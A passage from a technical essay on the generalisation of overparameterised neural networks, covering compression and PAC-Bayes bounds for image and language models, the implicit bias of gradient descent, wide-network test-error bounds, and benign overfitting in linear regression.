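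These bounds apply to the randomised network, whose weights are drawn anew from the distribution Q for each prediction. The trained weights lie well inside Q, but a bound on average error does not guarantee that any particular set of weights has low error. The bounds are also five to seven times the actual error of the randomised networks.

Zhou and colleagues used standard compression methods to tackle larger problems. On MNIST with all ten digits, they removed 98.5 per cent of the weights from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values. The compressed network took 8.1 KiB, or 6.2 KiB after the adjustment for flatness, and the error bound was 46 per cent.

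For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they started from a MobileNet, a network designed to be small. It was originally 5.93 MiB, or about 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each, slightly more than the number of training images. They compressed it to an effective size of 350 KiB, and it still classified 65 per cent of the training images correctly. The bound on test error was 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. The bound was 89 per cent when the correct class only had to be among the network's five best guesses.

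The guarantee is weak because 350 KiB is still more than two bits per training image. The square-root formula would give an error bound of over 120 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues got below 100 only by using a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a compressed network with random noise added to its weights. They also applied the plain Occam bound to SqueezeNet, another small network that its designers had already compressed, and obtained 98.6 per cent for the compressed network without added noise. AlexNet and the other large networks of the time still had no bound below 100 per cent.

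They also compressed networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, networks trained with a higher proportion of random labels lost accuracy faster. The description-length view predicts a difference in this direction, although random labels did not make the first half of the weights harder to remove.

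Lotfi and colleagues trained networks along random directions, which reduced the bound on error to 11.6 per cent on MNIST, 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, guessing has an error rate of 90 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues' method gives a bound of 100 per cent. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds cover networks trained in compressed form. They also found that shuffling the images' pixels made the networks less compressible.

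If compression changes the predictions, a guarantee for the compressed network does not automatically extend to the original. The original's test error is at most that of the compressed network plus the fraction of new inputs on which the two disagree. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate that fraction, and if it is small, the original network has nearly the same guarantee.

### Language models

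A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

The Occam bound is hard to apply to language models for two reasons. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, and the tokens in a document depend on one another, whereas the bound assumes independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss on any token by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guesses. They handled the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example.

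They trained a model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture along random directions, this time within low-rank updates to its weight matrices. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, and the compressed model's loss on new documents was 10.53. An ordinary model of the same size had a loss of 4.35, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76. The guarantee therefore covers a compressed and smoothed model that often writes ungrammatical text.

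Larger models trained in the same way, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10. All are only slightly better than the smallest model's bound, and the improvement does not grow steadily with size. I read this as evidence that increasing model size does not worsen the bound, which is already notable when the data set is fixed.

A second approach treats tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) use a bound for sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones. There are far more tokens than documents, so the models need much less compression. Rounding the weights after ordinary training compressed them enough, and the rounded models still wrote good text.

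| Model, rounded after training | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Within each family, the bound gets worse as the models get larger, because the file grows with the number of parameters while the data set stays the same. The bounds apply to rounded and smoothed models. They limit the average loss these models would have if the next token in each context from the data set were drawn again, so they don't cover new documents, which would contain new contexts.

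Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues tested whether the bound reflects more than simple word statistics by computing it for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table of counts was so large that the bound rose to 22.4. GPT-2's bound fell steadily with longer contexts and reached 7.6 with 1,024 tokens, so the compressed model had captured patterns that a table of counts could not store as briefly.

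Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, let the data grow with the model. They used checkpoints of the Pythia models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If each parameter takes b bits, the description length per token is then about b ln 2 / 20, whatever the size of the model. Their bound on the gap adds four terms:

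- the description length per token times the loss of uniform guessing;
- a term that depends on how much the loss varies between tokens;
- the cost of smoothing the predictions;
- the increase in loss from rounding the weights.

With typical values and 3 bits per parameter, the terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11. The first and third terms make up most of the total and stay constant as the models grow. The variation between tokens and the loss added by rounding both fall, so the bound improves with scale. The measurements used 4 bits per parameter and left out the largest, 12-billion-parameter model because rounding failed on it. The bound covers rounded and smoothed models.

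Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs from its data by adding up how far the loss at each point in training exceeded the final loss. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If that continues, the description length per token should fall as models grow, and the estimate should drop below the size of the rounded file at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is not a strict upper bound on description length, because it assumes that the trained model gives the shortest possible encoding of the data.

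These models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so they are not overparameterised in the sense used here, and their training loss is far from zero. The result helps explain why larger language models do not overfit more, but it applies less directly to networks that fit every training example.

### Wilson's argument for soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theory can explain why networks that fit their data perfectly still generalise. The usual way to prevent overfitting is to restrict the class of functions. Wilson instead recommends a very flexible class with a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data, and calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

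Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. Suppose we fit the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) and penalise the coefficient of xʲ by 10ʲ times its square. Both y = x and y = x³ fit exactly, but the first has a penalty of 10 and the second 1,000. The exact fit with the smallest penalty is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is nearly a straight line, even when the polynomial can have terms up to degree 150. If we move the middle point up to (0, 1), the fit adds a quadratic term. With enough terms, the same model can fit pure noise.

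Such a polynomial, like the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, can fit random data perfectly and still predict well when the data have a simple pattern. Wilson also shows a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no fixed number of parameters, fitting every label in CIFAR-10 after some were altered. Its accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of altered labels grew. These examples support the claim that neural networks are not the only models that behave this way.

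The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are the formal part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalisation should distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. Wilson points out that description length does this, but VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not. The bound can be computed for a network trained by any method, by putting its training error and the size of its compressed file into the formula.

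I find the argument convincing on one point, that existing theory can still give a guarantee for a class that can fit noise. The Occam bound gives one whenever the network found has a short enough description. It does not explain why ordinary training should find such networks. Wilson says that larger networks tend more strongly towards compressible solutions, perhaps because flat solutions take up a growing share of weight space, but calls the reason an open question.

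The measured bounds give mixed support for the claim that larger networks generalise better. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds rose slowly with width, and those for the rounded GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models rose faster with size. The bounds for language models trained in compressed form barely changed, and Finzi and colleagues' bound improved when the data grew along with the model. The trend depends on the compression method and on whether the data set is fixed, so these bounds do not yet show that widening a network makes its solution simpler.

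### Choosing a prior to suit the data

One objection is that anyone can make a function look simple by choosing the right prior. A lookup table of 100 training mangoes is useless for judging new ones. But if we could choose a prior after seeing the data and give this table a probability of 1, the Occam formula would guarantee a test error of at most 3 per cent.

The proof requires the prior to be fixed before the data arrive. Each function h gets a share δP(h) of the allowed failure probability δ, and the union bound works because these shares add up to at most δ. If the prior changes with the sample, there are no fixed shares to add up. A prior fixed in advance can match the data poorly, which makes the bound loose but still valid.

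The prior can depend on the data to some extent, but this loosens the bound. Zhou and colleagues prove that choosing the best of K priors listed in advance adds at most ln K to the divergence, so choosing among a million priors adds at most about 14. Dziugaite and Roy used a similar argument to tune the prior's variance. At their starting value, this added about 12, compared with a divergence of more than 5,000.

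Another option is to split the data, using one part to train the prior and only the other part to compute the bound (*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, 2021). This makes n in the bound smaller, but the network can still train on all the data, as Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues point out in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020). For an artificial problem with 100 training examples, they prove that the expected bound is vacuous for every prior chosen without data, while using 24 of the examples to choose the prior lowers it to about 15 per cent. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) shows that the same examples can be used for both the prior and the bound if the method for choosing the prior is differentially private, meaning that no single example has much influence on the result.

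Lotfi and colleagues' image bounds show how much difference a trained prior makes:

| Data set | Guessing | Bound, prior fixed without data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Both columns contain valid guarantees, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that only the fixed priors help explain generalisation. A prior trained on part of the data is centred on a network that already predicts well. Simply testing that network on the remaining examples gave a bound at least as good as earlier bounds with trained priors. The PAC-Bayes theorem then covers only the change from the prior to the final network, and leaves the prior's success unexplained. Wilson cites the trained-prior bound of 16.6 per cent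 for CIFAR-10 as a sign of how tight these bounds can be, but the fixed-prior bound of 58.2 per cent is the relevant one for explaining why networks generalise.

Someone who only wants a guarantee can get a better one from a test set. With 10,000 held-out examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability (δ = 0.05) that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

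Even a fixed prior may contain some information about the data. The compression bounds include the bits for the weights and for settings such as the number of random directions, but they take the network's architecture as given. Researchers chose many of today's architectures partly for their good results on these same benchmarks, and no term in the bound accounts for that choice.

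## The view that gradient descent selects good solutions

The Occam bound covers any network with a short description, but it does not explain why training would find one. Many researchers look for the explanation in gradient descent, which tends to reach some zero-error solutions rather than others, even when the loss contains no penalty favouring them. This tendency is called implicit bias. For linear models, a short proof identifies exactly which solution gradient descent reaches.

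### The least-norm solution in linear regression

Suppose a model has p weights w and outputs w·x for an input x. With n linearly independent inputs and p > n, infinitely many weight settings satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ on every example. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors changes the weights at each step by

η (r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ),

where η is the step size and rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the residual. Every change is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs throughout.

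With small enough steps the residuals shrink to zero, so the weights converge to a zero-error solution v that is itself such a sum. Any other zero-error solution has the form v + u. Both fit the data, so u·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since v is a sum of the xᵢ, u is perpendicular to v as well, and Pythagoras gives

|v + u|² = |v|² + |u|².

Every other solution is therefore longer than v.

One example with input (1, 2) and target 5 gives the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights from (0, 0) to 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5. The second step reaches (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the residual, and the weights converge in a straight line to (1, 2). This solution has a length of about 2.2, while (3, 1) and (5, 0), which also fit the example, have lengths of about 3.2 and 5.

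The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. If it starts from weights of (2, −1), which also give an output of 0, it takes the same steps and ends at (3, 1). For the new input (2, −1), the weights (1, 2) give 0 and the weights (3, 1) give 5. Starting at zero amounts to predicting no effect in directions that the training inputs do not cover, which is right for some data sources and wrong for others.

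The choice of units matters too. If we record the second measurement in units a tenth of the size, the input becomes (1, 20), and gradient descent from zero ends at parameters equivalent to (0.01, 2.49) in the old units. The norm is a property of the parameters, so the least-norm solution can be a different function when the units change.

### The maximum-margin separator

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so there is no least-norm solution for the weights to converge to. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. The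 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this separator as the counterpart of the least-norm solution in regression.

The theorem requires that some flat boundary through the origin separates the classes, that the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially, and that the steps are small enough. Any starting point will do. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

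where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example, with labels of +1 and −1.

The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. A correctly classified example with an output of size z contributes to each training step in proportion to about e^(−z), so an example at 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at 20. Late in training, almost all of each step comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the maximum-margin separator has a weight vector built only from those examples.

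The weights approach their limiting direction slowly. After t steps, the training loss has fallen as 1/t, but the distance from that direction has typically fallen only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its training error fell from 0.07 per cent to zero and its error on held-out photographs fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. The loss on those photographs rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because the network assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers as its weights grew.

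For deep networks, the theorem applies only when a single layer is trained, the loss converges to zero and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. Lyu and Li later proved a related result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that on MNIST and CIFAR, margins adjusted for the size of the weights kept growing after training error reached zero.

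These results partly explain why training should produce favourable margins, which the spectral margin bound left open. Gradient descent increases the margins relative to the size of the weights. The largest achievable margin depends on the data and may be tiny when the labels are random. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions of equal norm, so they expect further biases to determine which one training finds.

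### Low-rank solutions in matrix factorisation

In a network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, which changes which solutions gradient descent favours. Researchers study this effect in a two-layer network without ReLUs, where the two weight matrices multiply to form a single matrix. A typical task is to complete a table of shoppers' ratings for mangoes when many ratings are missing. Gradient descent adjusts the two matrices until their product matches the known ratings, but this requirement does not constrain the missing ones.

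If the factors start near zero, the completed table tends to have low rank, meaning every row is a combination of a few patterns. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so early in training a pattern grows at a rate proportional to its current size and its strength in the data. Suppose one pattern is twice as strong as another and both start at a size of one millionth. By the time the stronger one has grown a million-fold, to size 1, the weaker one has grown only a thousand-fold, to one thousandth. A larger starting size would leave less time for this gap to open.

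*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) proposed that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm when it starts near zero and takes very small steps. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The paper proved this for a special case, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended that theorem to products of any number of matrices.

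Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) disproved the general conjecture with counter-examples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They also showed that, under some assumptions, training two factors from infinitesimal initial values is equivalent to a greedy search that raises the rank step by step until the data fit. With three or more factors, the same behaviour appears with initial values closer in size to those used in practice.

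No other norm can take the nuclear norm's place, because in some matrix completion problems every norm grows towards infinity while the rank essentially falls towards its minimum. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that this happens with probability at least one half over the random start. Low rank and small norm can conflict even in a two-by-two matrix whose top-left entry x is unknown, with 1 in the top-right and bottom-left and 0 in the bottom-right. Setting x = 0 gives two singular values of 1 and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2. Setting x = 100 gives singular values of about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost of rank one but its nuclear norm is about 50 times as large. A preference for low rank therefore pushes x up without limit, while a preference for a small norm of any kind keeps x bounded.

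This is a serious objection to explaining deep networks by a single norm. The thesis argues that rank is the better measure, and finds the same tendency towards low rank in tensor factorisation, which multiplies factors to fill in tables with more than two dimensions. For ordinary ReLU networks, there is still no general description of which functions gradient descent tends to find.

### Stable minima at large step sizes

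The results so far mostly assume small steps, but large steps introduce their own bias. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is about ½λu², where u is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with step size η replaces u by (1 − ηλ)u. If ηλ exceeds 2, the distance grows at every step, so gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η, or 20 when η = 0.1.

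Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out what this limit implies for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The graph of such a network's output is a chain of straight segments. They bound the sum of the absolute changes in slope where the segments meet, with more weight given to changes in the middle of the data. At a stable minimum that fits the data exactly, this sum is at most 1/η − 1/2. Otherwise the bound has an extra term that depends on the training error, but in both cases the bound does not depend on the network's width m.

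Fitting noise requires a much larger total change in slope. If n inputs are evenly spaced and their labels are pure noise of size σ, neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart. Joining the labels with straight lines then gives slopes of order σn and about n bends, so the total change in slope is of order σn². A step size above order 1/n² therefore rules out zero error on such data, however wide the network is.

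Qiao and colleagues prove that, inside the range of the data, the mean squared error falls at the near-optimal rate of n^(−4/5), whereas kernel methods achieve n^(−2/3) at best. With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.0001 and 0.0005. The result assumes that training has reached an error no higher than that of the true function, which they checked in simulations but did not prove. It gives no guarantee near the edges of the data, where the weighting fades out, and extending the error bound to several inputs remains future work. It also attributes good predictions to the network's failure to fit noisy labels, so it cannot explain why networks that do fit them might still predict well.

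### Test-error bounds that do not grow with width

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, use the behaviour of gradient descent to bound test error. They compare the trained network with a simpler model built from its random starting weights. For each input, the simpler model treats the entries of the gradient of the starting network's output as fixed features and adds a weighted sum of them to that output. The weights in this sum have a norm of at most R/√m for each layer, where m is the network's width. The gradient's norm grows as √m, so the width cancels and R alone limits how far the model's output can move from its starting value.

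For inputs of length 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected test error is at most

4 × (lowest average logistic loss of the simpler model on the training data) + order of [LR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n)].

Cao and Gu's proof uses the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, so the loss is almost convex. On a convex loss, stochastic gradient descent does nearly as well, summed over all its steps, as the best fixed choice of weights. Training uses each example only once, so the network's error on an example just before updating on it is a fair test on new data. Averaging these errors gives the bound without counting functions or parameters. The final network is picked at random from those produced during training. A single pass through the data need not reach zero training error.

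The bound depends on the labels through how well the simpler model fits them. In another version, the main term is L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), up to logarithms, where Θ is the neural tangent kernel matrix for all layers. Here yᵀΘ⁻¹y is the squared length of the least-norm solution, the smallest weight change that fits the labels in the linearised network. If we replace Θ with H, the matrix for the hidden weights alone, the two inputs at 60 degrees from the convergence proof give 2/(2/3) = 3 when their labels are equal and 2/(1/3) = 6 when they are opposite. At 6 degrees the values are about 2 and 100. For random labels, the average of yᵀΘ⁻¹y grows at least in proportion to n, so the bound stops improving with more data.

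*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that falls as 1/n, whereas earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks fell as 1/√n. It assumes that the gradients at the start of training separate the classes with margin γ. The test loss, averaged over training, is then at most of order (L − 1)⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the factor for depth, this is the best possible rate.

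In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the first optimal rates for deep ReLU networks in regression. The rate depends on how smooth the target is and how rich the kernel is. In a standard case, where the target has a finite norm under the kernel and there are no further assumptions about the kernel, the excess error falls as 1/√n for n training examples. Training stops after about √n steps, or 224 for 50,000 examples, so the theorem does not require zero training error.

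All three results need enormous widths:

| Result | Width required | Width for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | n⁷ | 10³³ |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | n³d(L − 1)¹⁶/γ⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues, standard case | n^7.5 (L − 1)¹⁴ | 10³⁵ |

The widths leave out constants, logarithms and, for Cao and Gu, powers of L and R. The last column assumes one hidden layer, with γ = 1 where it applies. In Li, Guo and colleagues' formula, a second hidden layer multiplies the width by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

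Networks seem to follow the predicted rate at far smaller widths than the theorem requires. Li, Guo and colleagues trained networks of 128 units on an artificial problem in which the label depends on only two of the d inputs. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, in line with their theorem. With 64 examples and six inputs, the n³d in the theorem's width requirement is already 1.6 million.

### What extra width does

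In these theorems, a wider network follows its kernel more closely. As in the convergence proof, the sum over the m hidden units is divided by √m, so each unit moves less during training as the network widens, and the features the units compute hardly change. Beyond a certain width, adding units barely changes the trained function or the bound. This explains why wide networks do no worse than narrower ones, but not why they would keep improving with width.

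Other scalings let the features change. If the sum is divided by m instead, each unit has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width. Small starting weights have a similar effect. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study a network with one hidden layer learning a linear function from normally distributed inputs. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many arrangements of the hidden weights compute the function exactly. They prove that stochastic gradient descent with small enough starting weights, and no penalty on the weights, turns every unit towards one of two opposite directions set by the linear function. The resulting arrangement also has nearly the least total weight. But all the exact arrangements compute the same function, so which one gradient descent selects makes no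 difference to test error.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, allow the kernel to change during training. In one of their experiments it changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, far more than the wide-network theorems allow. They prove that if training never reduces the error in some direction of output space, that error has no effect on test predictions. Some label noise can therefore be harmless because the network never fits it. But a network with exactly zero training error has no such error left, so the noise it has fitted must be harmless for another reason. The operators in their theory depend on the path that training took, which makes them better at describing a finished run than at predicting one.

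### Gradient noise, optimisers and losses

Many researchers credited good generalisation to the random choice of examples at each step of stochastic gradient descent. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out photographs |
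|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, trained for longer | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty is the squared length of the gradient on each fixed block of photographs. Earlier analyses had found that small-batch training with finite steps behaves roughly as if its loss included this term. The full-batch runs still used random crops and flips of the photographs. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these with a fixed data set, enlarged tenfold, and removed every other source of randomness, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, against 95.20 per cent for small batches.

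Randomness is therefore unnecessary, but training is still biased, now by an explicit penalty. Most of the original gap of 20 percentage points came from poor optimisation, since the first full-batch networks did not fit the training data well either. With the gradient limit in place, the training loss was similar to that of small-batch training and the remaining gap was about two points, which suggests how much the bias matters.

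A broader objection is that networks generalise under many optimisers and losses, although these have different biases. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight, does not converge to the maximum-margin separator even on a simple linear problem. Losses that fall off only as a power of the output, or more slowly, also lead to a different separator. Defenders can reply that the choice of optimiser sometimes does affect test error, and Soudry and colleagues cite two 2017 papers suggesting that adaptive methods generalise worse. Different biases could also favour similar functions. But if almost any reasonable method works, the biases of gradient descent may explain only the last few points of accuracy, and the network and the data may explain most of it. Drawing weights at random until they fit the training data would test this directly,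 because it doesn't use gradient descent.

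## The view that fitting noise can be harmless in high dimensions

A network with zero training error has fitted any wrong labels in its training data. It can still predict well, because a model can fit this label noise in ways that barely change its output on new inputs, especially when the data have many dimensions.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a simple example. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values, plus 16 random bits irrelevant to the label. On average, 15 per cent of labels are wrong, so no method can have an error below 15 per cent on new noisy labels. The method stores 4,096 training examples in a lookup table. For an input in the table, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative value. Each vote includes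 about 512 examples, so the majority label is almost always correct. Fewer than one new input in a hundred is in the table, so the stored wrong labels rarely affect predictions, and the error on new examples is only 0.1 percentage points above the minimum.

Other methods fit the same training labels equally well but predict less accurately. The excess error is 0.5 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 13.1 points for a single full-depth tree. It is 12.5 points for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Nikolaou proves that all methods with zero training error store the same amount of label noise, about 0.6 bits per example in this task. They differ in how much of that noise reaches their predictions on new inputs.

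### The peak at p = n

Linear regression shows how the number of parameters affects the harm from fitting noise. Suppose each input x consists of p independent measurements, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β is the list of true weights. A linear model has one weight per measurement, so p is also the number of parameters. We use ordinary least squares when p is below the number of training examples, n, and the minimum-norm solution when p is above n. Gradient descent reaches this solution when its weights start at zero.

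The expected squared error in predicting β·x has two parts. The variance comes from noise in the training labels, and the bias is the error that would remain without noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give exact formulas:

- for p below n − 1, the variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1) and the bias is zero;
- for p above n + 1, the variance is σ²n/(p − n − 1) and the bias is |β|²(1 − n/p);
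- for p from n − 1 to n + 1, the expected error is infinite.

With n = 100, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 5, this gives:

| p | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The peak near p = n arises because the model has just enough weights to fit the noise, and only one way to fit it. With one example and one weight, fitting a noise value e changes the weight by e/x, where x is the input. This change is very large when x is close to zero, and the average squared change is infinite because the average of 1/x² is infinite.

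When a model has many more weights (p) than training examples (n), it can fit the noise with only small changes to its weights. Each training input has a squared length of about p, and different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The model can therefore fit a noise value e on input x by adding ex/p to its weights, which hardly affects its outputs on the other training examples. This change has a squared length of about e²/p, which is also the average squared change it causes in the output for a new input. Adding up n such changes gives a variance of about σ²n/p, or 0.10 for p = 1,000, close to the exact 0.11.

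The same effect weakens the model's estimate of the true weights, β. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of n training inputs, so it can capture only n of the p dimensions. On average it misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of β. At p = 1,000 fitting the noise does little harm, but the model has also learned little, since predicting zero every time would give an error of 5.

The fall in error after the peak therefore does not by itself favour large models. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) finds that, for independent inputs of equal variance, the lowest error is always at some p below n. It also finds that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty on the squared weights always beats a perfect fit in this setting.

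The result changes when extra parameters bring in information that a smaller model lacks. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, the target depends on 100 measurements, and the model uses a random p of them and is trained on n = 40 examples. With |β|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the formula gives an error of 1.04 with no measurements, 3.0 with 50 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best. These errors include the noise in the new label. If the modeller knows which measurements matter most and adds those first, the best p is again below n.

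Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which each input consists of many noisy readings of a few hidden variables, as the pixels of a photograph might. For natural settings of this model, the error keeps falling as p grows beyond n, and when p is very large, a ridge penalty no longer helps.

This curve, which falls, rises to a peak and falls again, has been called double descent since 2019, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to much earlier work, including an experiment by Duin on real data. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives similar error formulas for noisy data when the features are waves instead of normally distributed measurements.

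### When linear regression can absorb the noise

A good perfect fit needs a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, make this precise for minimum-norm regression. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from strongest to weakest. After removing the k strongest directions, we can measure the size of the remainder by two effective ranks:

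rₖ = (sum of the remaining λᵢ) / (largest remaining λᵢ)

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining λᵢ)² / (sum of the squares of the remaining λᵢ).

Both ranks count the remaining directions but give less weight to the weaker ones. They equal the number of remaining directions if all the variances are equal, and are close to 1 if one direction dominates. rₖ compares the total remaining variance with the variance of the strongest remaining direction, while Rₖ depends on how evenly the variance is spread over all of them. Rₖ is never smaller than rₖ.

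Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. The k* strongest directions carry what the model can learn, and the rest absorb the noise. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an error of

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*),

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the cost of hiding the noise in the weak directions. If k* is not small compared with n, the error is at least a constant times σ².

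Bartlett and colleagues call the inputs benign if, with the largest variance scaled to 1, three ratios approach zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small enough for the model to learn the signal;
- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions;
- n/R_k*, so that there are far more weak directions than examples.

The equal-variance inputs in the table fail the first condition, since r₀ = p, which exceeds n.

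Suppose instead that there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. The weak directions have a total variance of 10, so r₀ = 20 and r₀/n = 0.02. Removing the ten strong directions leaves a million equal ones, so k* = 10 and R_k* = 1,000,000. The noise adds about σ²(0.01 + 0.001), or 1.1 per cent of σ², up to a constant. By the same reasoning, fitting a noise value e through the weak directions changes the output by e on its own training input, but typically by about e/1,000 on a new one.

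The weak directions also act as a ridge penalty of about 10 on the ten strong weights, which shrinks them by about 1 per cent. This happens because the weak directions add about 10 to the squared length of every training input and almost nothing to the inner products between different inputs. The model fits every training label, but on new inputs it behaves almost like a regularised model with ten weights.

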